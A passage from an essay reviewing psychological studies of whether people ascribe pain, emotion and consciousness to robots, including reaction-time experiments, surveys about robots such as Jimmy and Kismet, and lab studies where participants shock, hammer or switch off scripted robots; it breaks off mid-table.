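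Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose that people take 950 milliseconds on average to deny that an ant feels pain, and 800 to deny that a fire engine does. The difference is 150 milliseconds. Some of this may have nothing to do with feelings, because people may simply take longer to recognise the ant. Suppose they also take 850 milliseconds to deny that the ant is white and 780 to deny that the fire engine is white. The extra time that goes with pain is then:

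ant: 950 − 850 = 100 milliseconds

fire engine: 800 − 780 = 20 milliseconds

difference: 100 − 20 = 80 milliseconds

Only these 80 milliseconds could reflect an inclination that the person had to overcome. They could also have other causes.

One explanation is that "ant" and "pain" are more closely related than "fire engine" and "pain", because people associate insects with animals and animals with pain. People are generally slower to reject a false statement when its terms are related. They take longer to deny that a bat is a bird than to deny that a bat is a teacup, and this can happen without any automatic inclination to believe that bats are birds. Common phrases could have a similar effect, since people talk about angry wasps more than about angry rivers. The familiarity of a pairing can also affect how quickly people read and understand it, whether or not they think it is true.

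Uncertainty is a more serious rival explanation because it requires only one kind of reasoning. Someone unsure whether ants feel pain will take longer to answer than someone who is sure that trucks don't. Arico and colleagues say that the conflict creates uncertainty that takes time to resolve, so a slow denial cannot by itself show whether the uncertainty came from two competing processes or from simply not knowing. The times for "yes" answers would help distinguish these explanations. If an automatic inclination favours "yes", people should accept "an ant feels pain" quickly and reject it slowly. If they are just unsure, both answers should be slow.

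The comparison also involves a selection effect. People said "yes" to insects in 70% of trials, so they denied feelings to insects in at most 30%, whereas they denied feelings to vehicles in nearly all trials. The insect denials may come disproportionately from unusually cautious participants, or from difficult items such as whether a beetle feels happy. Either would raise the average response time for insect denials even if participants weren't suppressing an inclination to say "yes".

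Plants are the biggest problem for the AGENCY model. According to Björnsson and Shepherd, people were slow to deny feelings to plants as well as to insects. But plants lack the agent cues, so if the model is right, people should have had no inclination to overcome. Whether something is alive predicts slow denials better than whether it is an agent. A defender could say that some other conflict slows people down for plants, perhaps because living things in general seem closer to things that can feel. That is quite possible, but the same conflict could then explain some or all of the delay for insects.

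People quickly accepted ascriptions of feeling for insects but not for plants. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that such quick ascriptions are associated with the category of agent, but weak evidence that people who deny that something has feelings have suppressed an inclination to ascribe them.

### Extending the model to robots

Robots would have made a better test, because most people believe that machines have no feelings. The case for applying the model to robots rests largely on argument. In *You, Robot*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols hold that ascriptions to robots come from the same dual-process system as ascriptions to anything else. If so, people should be inclined to ascribe pain to a robot with agent cues.

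This seems to conflict with survey results. Sytsma and Machery found that people tend to deny that the simple robot Jimmy feels pain, although they described him as having two of the cues, interactive behaviour and a distinctive path of movement. Fiala and his co-authors reply that people filling in a survey have time to reflect, and so can draw on the common belief that robots have no pain or emotion. Their denials would then be weak evidence of what the low road inclined them to say.

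Adleberg gives a similar argument using R2-D2, the beeping robot from *Star Wars*. If she ran into R2-D2 at a coffee shop, she says, its movement, responsive beeps and eye-like camera might strongly compel her to see it as an agent. But she would also recognise it as a robot, and because she believes robots are mechanisms, she would conclude that it isn't conscious. A barista who had never heard of robots would have no such belief and would probably ascribe consciousness to it. This is a prediction about an imaginary barista. The nearest real cases are infants, who treat responsive objects as able to see, but nobody has measured their views about robot pain.

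*You, Robot* goes further than it needs to in claiming that reflection should make people reluctant to ascribe mental states in general to robots. It supports this claim with an experiment on whether people say that a robot "saw green", but Sytsma disputes the experiment's design. He also objects that a common belief about pain and emotion implies only that people will resist ascribing pain and emotion to robots.

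Sytsma and Machery had some evidence that reflection does not change whether people ascribe seeing to a robot. They gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer, and found no correlation between their scores and whether they said Jimmy saw blue. In another study, people took the test before reading about Jimmy, and most of those who got at least one question right still said that he saw blue. So did most people who read the story on a barely legible printout, which the researchers used because earlier work suggested that difficult print makes people think harder. If these methods did induce reflection, it did not make people reject robot minds in general, but it could still make them reject robot pain.

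Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, describes findings from owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners, similar to those that *You, Robot* draws on. One owner hesitated to send "Spot" away for maintenance for fear of getting a replacement back, and others worried about objects their Roombas might choke on. But being attached to Spot is not the same as ascribing pain to it, and "choke" is an ordinary word for a machine getting blocked. Takayama also reports that other owners see their Roombas as plain machines, even though these move in much the same way. A defender of the model has to say that these owners either suppress the inclination or have stopped having it, and we cannot tell which from the anecdotes.

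### A disposition that reflection can always block

Sytsma sums up the defence as "Dispositions can be blocked." This is a fair point, since sugar is soluble even when nobody puts it in water, but it makes the model hard to refute. If people say that a robot with eyes feels pain, a defender can attribute this to the low road, and if they deny it, the defender can say that the high road intervened. When people ascribe thoughts to something without any agent cues, as they do to God, the defender can say that they reasoned their way there.

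In a later study that illustrates the difficulty, Sytsma and Machery described Jimmy either with or without a face whose changing expressions appeared on a monitor. Either way, people tended to say that he saw blue but did not feel pain. A face is one of the model's cues, so this looks like a failed prediction. A defender of the model can reply that the participants only read about the face and had time to reflect.

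Knowledge can prevent an ascription in more than one way. Adleberg's main thesis is that people who understand how a system works mechanically are unlikely to see it as an agent in the first place. She argues that we treat things as agents partly to explain behaviour we can't explain otherwise, and notes that people don't ascribe mental states to shapes moving in a straight line at constant speed. She also cites a study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which people ascribed less free will and moral responsibility to characters whose behaviour the researchers had described in neuroscientific terms.

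On this view, a person who thinks of Jimmy as a camera on wheels never classifies it as an agent, so there is no inclination to suppress. With R2-D2, the inclination arises and the person overrides it, but the answer on a questionnaire is the same denial. Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, think the model also helps to explain why a physical account of the brain always seems to leave consciousness out. A description of brain tissue includes no eyes and nothing that responds to us, so it does not trigger the low road.

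To be testable, the model has to say when an inclination should show itself despite the high road. It does imply some such predictions:

- Adding an agent cue to a robot, and changing nothing else, should make people quicker to ascribe pain to it or slower to deny it. If a well-powered experiment with a visible, moving robot found neither effect, that would count against the sufficiency thesis.
- People who have little chance to reflect should ascribe pain to such a robot more often than people who can take their time.
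- The cue should strengthen quick ascriptions of pain as well as quick ascriptions of seeing. If it affected only seeing, the low road would distinguish between mental states after all.
- Quick, automatic ascriptions of feeling to things that people do not class as agents would count against the necessity thesis. The slow denials for plants come closest to this, but in 90% of trials people did not say "yes" to feelings in plants.

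No single result would be decisive, because the theses are about what typically happens. A defender could also say that the cue was too weak, or that the belief about machines takes effect too fast for a time limit to stop it. But if the belief takes effect as quickly and automatically as the cue, there is little difference between the low road and the high road.

### Determinism and ascribed consciousness

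Björnsson and Shepherd tested the link between agency and consciousness using answers given without time pressure. Their online participants read about an imaginary world with a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. The machine's inner workings were either deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, or indeterministic, so that the same inputs can produce different behaviour. Earlier work had shown that people ascribe less free will and responsibility in deterministic scenarios, so the researchers expected them to ascribe less consciousness too.

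Another pair of stories varied whether scientists could predict the humanoid's behaviour and so control it. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with the statement that the humanoid probably has a conscious mental life, for example that it sees colours and feels emotions such as joy or fear.

| Mean agreement that the humanoid is conscious | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
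|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (151 people) | 2.54 | 4.17 | 3.22 | 3.72 |
| Study 2 (79 people) | 2.71 | 3.98 | not tested | not tested |
| Study 3 (300 people) | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |

People ascribed significantly more consciousness to the indeterministic humanoid in all three studies, although the difference shrank from 1.63 points to 0.63. The average answer for the indeterministic humanoid was still close to neutral, so indeterminism made people less sceptical but did not convince them. Controllability had no significant effect in either study that tested it.

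The statement in the first study also mentioned consciously making decisions, so people might have disagreed with it only because they doubted that a deterministic machine decides anything. Björnsson and Shepherd removed that part in the second study to address this objection, and the effect remained.

Björnsson and Shepherd present the result as support for the AGENCY model against Sytsma's criticism that the evidence favours it for implicit ascriptions but not for explicit ones. Their studies show that information about how a machine produces its behaviour can change what people explicitly say about its consciousness. But the agency they study is free and morally responsible action, while Arico and his colleagues define an agent so minimally that an ant qualifies. The humanoid behaved in the same human-like way in both versions, so the low-road cues did not vary. The statement also combined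 seeing colours with joy and fear, and did not mention pain.

It is also unclear whether the effect depends on agency. In the third study, participants also rated whether the humanoid has free will, deliberates, knows right from wrong and is responsible for what it does. The researchers compared statistical models of how these ratings might influence one another. They found evidence that determinism lowers ascribed consciousness through one or more of these judgments, but the evidence was in the weakest category that counts as evidence on their scale. They acknowledge that participants may have struggled with the complicated statements, and that the ratings may all reflect one general idea of agency, in which case little can be learned about its parts from the analysis.

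The results from the controllability stories cast doubt on the explanation through free will. In the third study, people rated the uncontrollable humanoid about one point higher on free will than the controllable one (3.90 against 2.91). Indeterminism had raised free will ratings by 1.42 points and consciousness ratings by 0.63. If consciousness ratings followed free will ratings at that rate, they should have been about 0.4 points higher for the uncontrollable humanoid, but they were 0.18 points lower. Björnsson and Shepherd suggest that the controllability stories may draw attention away from the humanoid's inner life and towards the scientists.

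The wording of the deterministic story might also have mattered. In that story, the humanoid would behave "in the exact same way each time", which makes it sound like a clockwork toy. People may have concluded that it was too simple to be conscious, without thinking about free will.

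## Why people deny robots pain and emotion when asked

When people read about a robot and have time to think, most deny that it feels pain or emotion, even if they say it can see or hold beliefs. Researchers largely agree on this but disagree about the cause. The two-process explanation holds only if a general belief about machines overrides an inclination to say that the robot has these feelings. Several other explanations don't depend on such an inclination.

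### A sociable robot at the bottom of the list

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity or judgement, such as the capacity to feel pain. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of it. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

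The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters, and found two groups. Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage, accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings, and agency accounted for another 8%.

Kismet's score of almost zero on Experience shows only that it came at or near the bottom of the 13 characters in the survey. Gray and colleagues explain in their supporting material that they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and every answer was a comparison. Kismet would have received the same score if people thought it feels a little, but less than everything else on the list. *How Conscious Is Your Robot?*, a blog post about the survey, therefore goes too far when it infers from this score, which was lower than the dead woman's, that most people don't think the robot is conscious at all. The dead woman is also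 a strange comparison, because the survey told people to draw on their own beliefs about the dead, and 70% of the respondents were Christian.

Even so, Kismet's low rank is informative, because the respondents knew that it had agent cues. They saw its photograph and read that it picks up people's social signals and replies with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling. Kismet still ranked at the bottom for feeling, though the respondents knew its face and responsive behaviour only from a picture and a few lines of text. They also said it would pain them more to harm characters with more Experience (a correlation of 0.85). If people acted on those opinions, they should have few qualms about hitting a robot.

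The philosopher Bryce Huebner (2010) found a similar division with a robot that behaves like a human. According to Scientific American, people accepted that such a robot believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy. Believing is also a mental state, so these people did not reject all mental words for a machine. Huebner also described mixed cases, such as a human with a computer for a brain and a robot with a human brain, and people divided fairly evenly over some of them.

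### Jimmy sees red but does not feel the shock

Philosophers usually class both seeing red and feeling pain as phenomenally conscious states. *Two conceptions of subjective experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2010) tested whether ordinary people do the same. Each participant read about either Jimmy, a simple robot, or Timmy, an undergraduate who behaved in the same way. One story was about seeing a red box and another about an electric shock. Participants answered a question such as "Did Jimmy see red?" on a seven-point scale, where an average above 4 leans towards yes. A second experiment asked about anger and the smell of a banana.

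| Average answer, people without philosophical training | Jimmy (robot) | Timmy (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw red | 5.15 | 5.98 |
| Felt pain | 2.54 | 6.15 |
| Felt anger | 3.06 | 5.84 |
| Smelled banana | 3.89 | 5.83 |

Jimmy and Timmy did the same things, so a difference in behaviour cannot explain the gap between them for pain. The verb "feel" does not explain the denial of anger either, because the answers were the same when the question was whether Jimmy "was angry". People with philosophical training, by contrast, on average denied both that Jimmy saw red (3.48) and that he felt pain (2.02).

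People disagreed a good deal more than the averages show. Answers about Jimmy's pain had a mean of 2.54 and a standard deviation of 1.99, which is possible on a seven-point scale only if some people answered 6 or 7. So a minority said fairly firmly that a box-moving robot felt pain. Reflection may have failed to block their inclination to ascribe pain to him, but they may equally have thought about it and concluded that he felt it.

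People still denied that Jimmy felt pain in the follow-up that gave him an expressive face on a monitor. He originally had no face, so one could argue that he was too bare a machine for people to ascribe feelings to him. The follow-up is the most direct test of an agent cue among the Jimmy studies, since the face was the feature that varied, and it does not support the idea that such cues shape what people say about pain after they have had time to think.

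People's denials when asked are weaker evidence about their inclinations. *Feeling robots and human zombies* suggests that a human-looking robot may be unsettling because it appears to have a human mind, and people may need to see a face for that to happen.

### The dispute over seeing

Fiala, Arico and Nichols accept that people deny that Jimmy feels pain, but doubt that people really think he sees. They argue that participants in the original study had no other way to say that Jimmy had processed the colour of the box, so participants said "saw" when they meant something like "detected".

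To test this, they told people about Jimmy or Timmy fetching a green box and asked them to choose every statement that seemed right from a list. The statements were, in order, "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box", then a false one about the red box to catch careless readers. Only 7 of 25 people (28%) chose "Jimmy saw green", while 16 of 28 (57%) chose "Timmy saw green".

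The answers about the human suggest that people can leave out a statement without denying it. Timmy is a normal undergraduate who has just picked out a box by its colour, yet 43% of people did not choose "saw green" for him and half did not choose "detected green". Presumably none of them thought Timmy was blind, so they would have accepted these statements if someone had asked.

Sytsma suggests several reasons. The first two statements were about "green" and the others about "the green box", which could make the first two sound odd beside the rest. "Detected" came before "saw", and people who took the words to mean the same thing may have chosen only one. The sample was also small and had not excluded people trained in philosophy, who are less willing to say that Jimmy sees. Sytsma then ran four studies that removed these features step by step.

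| Study | What changed | People choosing "Jimmy saw ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Fiala, Arico and Nichols | (original list) | 28% |
| Sytsma, first | Larger sample without philosophers, blue box | 42% |
| Sytsma, second | "Saw blue" became "saw the blue box" | Just over half |
| Sytsma, third | "Saw" moved to the top, "detected" to fourth place | A larger majority |
| Sytsma, fourth | "Detected" removed | Significantly more than half |

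In the last study, 44 of 64 people (69%) chose "saw", judging by the test statistic that Sytsma gives. They could have reported Jimmy's success by choosing "located" or "identified" instead, which counts against the claim that people say "saw" only because they have no other word available.

The individual increases are less certain than the overall rise. The first, from 28% to 42%, was not statistically significant, and the studies used different groups of people, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Removing "detected" also raises the worry that Fiala and his co-authors started with, because anyone who wanted to say that Jimmy detected the box no longer had the best word for it. But a majority had already chosen "saw" in the third study, when "detected" was still an option.

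The robot barely changed, yet the share of people who seemed to credit it with sight went from about a quarter to about two thirds. A list like this measures which descriptions people prefer when they see them side by side. Someone can leave "saw" unticked without denying that Jimmy sees, and someone who ticks it may be speaking loosely. The colour matters too, and Sytsma switched from red to blue because a few people had taken "sees red" to mean the robot was angry. It would be unwise to quote any single percentage from such a study as the proportion of people who think robots see.

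The format of the question does not seem to explain why people denied that Jimmy felt pain. People who read about the electric shock also had no way to say that he "registered damage" or "detected the current". If, as Fiala and his co-authors argued, a lack of alternatives pushes people towards yes, it should have raised the answers about pain too, but these stayed well below the midpoint. However, researchers have not tested the question about pain with the same series of variations.

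### Are these answers reflective?

Critics object to the Jimmy studies for opposite reasons. Sytsma and Machery used people's answers to challenge the philosophers' idea of consciousness. The philosopher Brian Talbot argued in 2012 that those answers came from the low road, and that only reflective answers could challenge that idea. Fiala, Arico and Nichols argue that the answers are too reflective to reveal the low road.

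Sytsma and Machery replied to Talbot with the three experiments on reflection that used the Cognitive Reflection Test and hard-to-read print. In one question from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to give the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the right answer is five. People who get such questions right have probably checked their first thought, so they should be less likely to say that Jimmy sees if that answer is a careless first thought. They weren't, and most people in the other two experiments also said that he saw blue.

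These results answer Talbot reasonably well if the test and the bad printing made people think harder about Jimmy. But people can puzzle over a smudged word without giving any more thought to robots. Sytsma also grants that people in the original study may have answered from the low road, if the low road and the high road agree about seeing. He concludes only tentatively that their answers were reflective.

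The evidence on robot pain has a larger gap. All three experiments asked whether Jimmy saw blue, not whether he felt pain, so they can't show whether reflection leads people to deny his pain. If it does, people with low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test should ascribe pain to Jimmy more often than people with high scores, and hard-to-read printing should make everyone deny it more often. For now, the main evidence that people reflect before denying Jimmy's pain is that they had time to, but people with plenty of time often answer surveys without much thought.

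### Robots that could pass for people

Jimmy is a camera on wheels, so people may deny him pain because he is so simple. Two groups of researchers have ruled out that explanation by describing complex robots.

In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) tested whether ordinary people share a view they call nomological behaviourism, which holds that the laws of nature guarantee that a robot disposed to behave outwardly exactly like a conscious being would itself be conscious. Participants considered imaginary robots of silicon and steel that were disposed to behave exactly like familiar living things. They largely refused to ascribe to the robots the sensations they ascribed to the living things. McLaughlin and Rose also accept that eyes, faces and human-sounding voices affect our "initial gut reactions" to robots, but they see no conflict between having such a reaction and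 believing that the machine has no mind.

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave the robot a real human face. In one experiment, 301 people each saw a picture of a pharmacy employee. One group saw a woman and read that she was human. Another saw the same picture and read that it showed an advanced humanoid robot. A third saw Erica, an existing robot that looks almost human. Everyone rated from 0 to 10 how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

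| What people saw | What they read | Consciousness and soul (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a woman | Human | 8.60 |
| The same photograph | Advanced robot | 1.68 |
| Erica | Robot | 0.90 |

Replacing Erica's picture with a real woman's raised the average by 0.78 points, and changing the word "robot" to "human" under the woman's picture raised it by 6.92. Appearance therefore had a small but statistically significant effect, while believing the employee was human rather than a robot had an effect about nine times as large. Only five participants said they did not believe the woman was a robot, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

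A second experiment, with 201 people, described the robot more fully. It would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", would look and move like a human, could hold long conversations without being found out, and could do everything at work that a human employee does. People gave it an average of 1.72 for having consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.01 for the woman described as human. For being a living organism, they gave the robot 0.95 and the woman only 7.62, which is oddly low and suggests that some participants misread or distrusted the description.

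Neither experiment asked about pain. Pain presumably requires consciousness, so someone who gives a robot 1 out of 10 for consciousness is unlikely to say that it feels pain. But the ratings are harder to interpret because they combined consciousness with having a soul, and many people who think a dog can feel pain would hesitate to say that it has a soul.

### What might explain the denial

The simplest explanation is that people rely on what Fiala, Arico and Nichols call a cultural platitude, that robots are incapable of pain or emotion. This fits the two-process explanation well, because people can draw on that belief when they reason deliberately (the "high road").

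If people deny robots pain and emotion because of a cultural belief, that belief should be open to change, and De Freitas and colleagues have some evidence that it is. They showed 200 people a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they couldn't. Agreement that robots could eventually have conscious minds averaged 6.36 out of 10 after the video arguing that they could and 3.02 after the one arguing that they couldn't. However, the researchers had also asked viewers to write down why the professor was probably right, which puts some pressure on people to agree afterwards. It is also easier to accept that a future robot could be conscious than to say that the one in front of you is in pain.

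The cultural explanation, that people say robots don't feel pain because they believe it, comes close to restating the finding. It doesn't explain why people came to believe that robots don't feel pain but not that robots can't see. The other explanations address this difference.

#### Pleasant and unpleasant states

On the valence account, people deny robots any state that is pleasant or unpleasant for the one who has it. Sytsma and Machery tested this with smells, which can be pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. They asked whether Jimmy smelled banana, vomit or isoamyl acetate, a chemical that few people know by name. People who don't know the chemical can't think of its smell as pleasant or disgusting, so on this account they should find it easier to say that Jimmy smelled it. As predicted, the average rating was higher for the chemical (5.31) than for banana (4.11) or vomit (4.15).

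This result is interesting but not strong. The averages for banana and vomit are close to the neutral point of 4, so people didn't deny Jimmy these smells the way they denied him pain. The difference between the chemical and the familiar smells was also not reliably larger for the robot than for the human. "Isoamyl acetate" sounds like something a laboratory would build a machine to detect, which would explain its high average without involving pleasure or disgust.

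Other findings show that valence cannot fully explain why people deny robots mental states. Consciousness is not pleasant or unpleasant in itself, yet people denied it to robots that looked and behaved exactly like humans.

#### Pain as something in the body

According to Sytsma's later "naive" account, people answer differently about seeing red and feeling pain because they think there is red for Jimmy to see but no pain for him to feel. This explanation doesn't assume that people have any view about what conscious experience is.

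The account has more trouble with smells. If redness is on the box, the smell of a banana is in the air around the banana, and people should say that Jimmy smells it as readily as they say that he sees red. Instead, their answers about smell were neutral. The account also has trouble with anger, since nobody thinks of anger as a quality of the things around them. It only partly explains the answers about pain. Most people would say that a shock puts a pain in Timmy's hand, but the account doesn't explain why they think the same shock puts none in Jimmy's metal gripper. They probably believe that metal can't feel pain, which is a belief about what robots are made of.

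#### What a robot is for

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan think that people judge whether a robot has a mental state by the robot's function, meaning roughly what it is set up to do and what causes its states and follows from them. In two experiments on smells and felt emotions, they found that people's answers about a simple robot depended on assumptions about its function and not on valence. On this view, people deny that Jimmy feels pain because pain serves no purpose in a machine that moves boxes, whereas seeing does.

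The function account predicts that people will ascribe feelings to a robot with the right description. *The analytic functionalists were probably right*, a blog post on this research, reports that they do, and that people are as willing to ascribe happiness and anger to a ghost as to a living human, provided the ghost's states play the same causal roles. Because a ghost has no body, this finding counts against the view that people ascribe feelings only to things made of flesh. *Attribution functionalism* defends the same general position, arguing that experiments that seem to show an independent effect of having a body also gave the embodied character more things it could do.

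People deny sensation and consciousness even to robots that match humans in everything they do, which is a problem for this account. Its defenders can fairly reply that robots may behave like humans but function differently inside. A reader may suppose that the pharmacy robot produces the right words and expressions through a quite different process, in which nothing plays the part of fear or pain. But this reply makes the account harder to test, because the experimenter would have to describe the robot's inner workings in detail without making it sound like a machine.

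#### Seeing the mechanism

Adleberg's suggestion about this effect is that understanding something as a mechanism stops us from seeing it as an agent. In support, Adleberg cites a brain-imaging study by Anthony Jack and colleagues. Participants either answered questions about what characters in stories and films were thinking, or solved physical puzzles, such as where a flare fired straight up from a moving snowmobile would land. When participants thought about minds, activity rose in one brain network and fell in another, and the reverse happened when they thought about mechanisms. If the two kinds of thinking do suppress each other, someone picturing Jimmy's camera, wheels and arms would find it harder to think of him as hurt.

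But the same description did not stop people from saying that Jimmy saw red. If thinking about mechanisms made people less willing to ascribe mental states in general, they should have been reluctant to say this too. People also don't need a description of parts to deny robots pain or emotion, since those who looked at a photograph of a woman and read that she was a robot learned nothing about wheels or circuits. Adleberg could answer that the word "robot" is enough to make people assume a mechanism. But then the denial comes from what people already believe about robots, much as Fiala and his colleagues say.

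#### Biology and convenience

When De Freitas and colleagues interviewed people about robots indistinguishable from humans, many eventually gave biology as their reason for preferring humans. In the experiment that included ratings for being a living organism, people who gave lower ratings for this also gave lower ratings for consciousness, empathy and the rest. This fits the idea that people think only living things can feel, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary aliveness separately from being a robot. The idea would explain why people denied that Jimmy, Kismet and the pharmacy robot could feel. The ghost is the obvious exception, although it was once alive.

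De Freitas and colleagues call the denial "anti-robot speciesism" and regard it as motivated, a way of keeping humans special. They compare it to how people think about eating meat. People rate kangaroos as less able to suffer when told that they are food animals, which makes eating them more comfortable. In a further experiment, describing robots as workers in hazardous conditions made people less willing to say that the robots could comprehend being harmed, and less morally concerned about them. The hazards should not affect what a robot can comprehend, so people do seem to have answered partly out of convenience.

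The basic denial need not be a prejudice. Someone can accept the description of the perfect robot, which would look, move, talk and work like a human, and still sincerely doubt that it would experience anything, as McLaughlin and Rose do. A person with this doubt has no need to protect the status of humans, and may never have felt inclined to think that the robot was conscious.

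## How people act when told to hurt or switch off a robot

If people who deny that robots feel pain have never been inclined to think they do, they should have no trouble hurting one. Several researchers have put people in a room with a robot and asked them to give it electric shocks, hit it or switch it off. Most people did as they were asked, though many hesitated or complained first. The researchers didn't ask any of the adults whether the robot was in pain, so we have to infer whether they ascribed pain to it from what they did and how they explained it.

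### Electric shocks

In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) looked for the limits of the media equation, a theory that people treat computers and other media much as they treat other people. They copied an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which participants gave a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for making mistakes. Milgram's learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain and eventually begged them to stop.

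In the new version the learner was a robot, connected by cables to the participant's console. The robot could show emotions on its face, and it shook its arms harder as the voltage went up. It also said things such as "Please, please stop" and "That was too painful, the shocks are hurting me." The 20 participants were students or employees of a technical university in Eindhoven. They had to add 15 volts after every mistake the robot made, and if they wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on.

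All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and colleagues copied, 40% of participants went that far, and the average final shock was 315 volts. The researchers took Milgram's figures from his published work and did not run a human group of their own.

This robot gave more direct signs of pain than any other in these experiments. It had a face, reacted to each shock, and said that the shocks hurt. If those cues inclined people to think it was in pain, they didn't do so strongly enough to make anyone stop. The researchers say that participants showed compassion for the robot, but they don't report how many did or how they showed it.

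People who complied fully may still have ascribed pain to the robot. Many of Milgram's participants also went to 450 volts, and most of them presumably believed that a man was suffering. Bartneck and Hu (2008) also point out in *Exploring the abuse of robots* that, because everyone in the robot experiment reached the maximum, it could not detect differences in how willing people were to go on.

Bartneck and Hu also discuss an experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues in which the learner was a virtual character. Of the 23 people who could see the character, 17 gave it the highest shock and six stopped earlier. Everyone in a group who could not see it gave the highest shock. Six is a small number, but the participants knew that nobody was getting hurt, so the sight of a suffering figure may affect some people whatever they believe about it. The six may also have stopped because it was unpleasant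 to watch.

### A hammer and a robot that follows a torch

In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) told 25 students to "kill" a robot with a hammer. The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy that uses two light sensors to crawl towards light. For 14 of the students, the researchers set both sensors to full sensitivity, so the robot followed the student's torch. For the other 11, they turned one sensor down to its minimum, so the robot wandered roughly at random.

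The researchers call these robots "smart" and "stupid", and the students rated the smart one as more intelligent. But the robots came close to differing only in contingent interaction, because one followed the student's torch and the other mostly did not. The experiment therefore comes closer than the iCub studies to varying a robot's responsiveness while keeping its appearance the same.

After three minutes, a laptop always announced that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and said the robot had to die before it could pass on its "genes". If students hesitated, the experimenter told them killing it was absolutely necessary for the study. They had to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving and its lights went out, and all of them did. On average, they hit the stupid robot 9.6 times and the smart one 3.4 times.

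We can't tell from the number of blows whether the students held back with the robot that had responded to them. They had to keep hitting it until it was dead, so the number depends on how hard and how accurately they hit. A student who couldn't bear to hit the robot hard might tap it a dozen times, while one who didn't care might finish it with one blow. The researchers also suggest that a single hard blow could be a mercy killing, meant to spare the robot suffering. So a student who was inclined to think the robot could suffer might have hit it either more or less often than the others.

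The result is also only barely significant (p = 0.045), and the robot's intelligence had no significant effect on how many pieces it broke into. The researchers had planned to time how long students hesitated before the first blow, which would have been easier to interpret, but a video camera fault left them without the sound they needed.

Another possibility is that students were gentler with the smart robot because they thought it cost more. Bartneck and colleagues reply that a person about to kill a horse would think about the ethics before the price. This is true of horses, but in applying it to the robot they assume that the students saw it as something like a living thing, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

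Some of the students' comments suggest reluctance, such as "I didn't like to kill the poor boy" and "The robot is innocent." Almost everyone laughed near the end. Bartneck and colleagues see this as a release of tension and compare it to the laughter that one of Milgram's participants described trying to stifle. They may be right, but the students may also have found it funny to kill a toy beetle for failing an intelligence test, and their comments may have been partly jokes.

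### Robots that plead

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, asked people to switch a robot off instead of hitting it with a hammer. They used iCat, a cat-like robot 38 cm tall whose face can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. Each participant spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat as a partner. The researchers varied how good iCat's suggestions were and how agreeably it made them. An experimenter in another room controlled everything the robot did.

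Before the game, participants read that they would have to switch the iCat robot off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the instruction came over a walkie-talkie, iCat began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial to switch it off. All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, although nobody pressured them to.

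People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off an agreeable robot that had given good advice, compared with 11.8 seconds for a disagreeable robot that had given bad advice. The averages for the other two combinations were 15.3 seconds (good advice, disagreeable) and 17.7 seconds (bad advice, agreeable). Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and the researchers warn readers to treat the results with great care.

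All the robots begged, so the begging cannot explain why people treated them differently. The differences depended on how helpful and pleasant the robot had been during the game. Bartneck and colleagues argue that people must have seen the helpful robot as more alive, since otherwise switching it off "would not matter". That inference seems hasty, because people can hesitate to delete an old saved game or a long correspondence without thinking that it is alive, and these participants had just read that they would be destroying something permanently. Bartneck writes, in an email printed in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots, especially when they beg for*, that people hesitate particularly when the robot would lose its memory or personality. Even if people saw iCat as alive, that would not mean they ascribed pain to it.

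The timing is also flawed. The clock ran from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off", so it included any time people spent listening to the robot. Someone who waited out of ordinary politeness for the robot to finish speaking would look reluctant to switch it off.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, avoided this flaw by starting to time participants after the robot had finished speaking. They also varied whether it pleaded. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao was chatty with some participants, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and businesslike with others, just recording their answers. An experimenter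 in another room chose its lines from a script.

A voice over the loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch off the robot if they wanted to. With 43 of them, Nao objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would not "brighten up again". Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent. This effect of a spoken objection is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a cue changes what adults do to a robot. Whether Nao had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to their decisions.

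It did make a difference to how long people took if they decided to switch Nao off.

| Average time before trying to switch Nao off | Nao objects | Nao stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a chatty interaction | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
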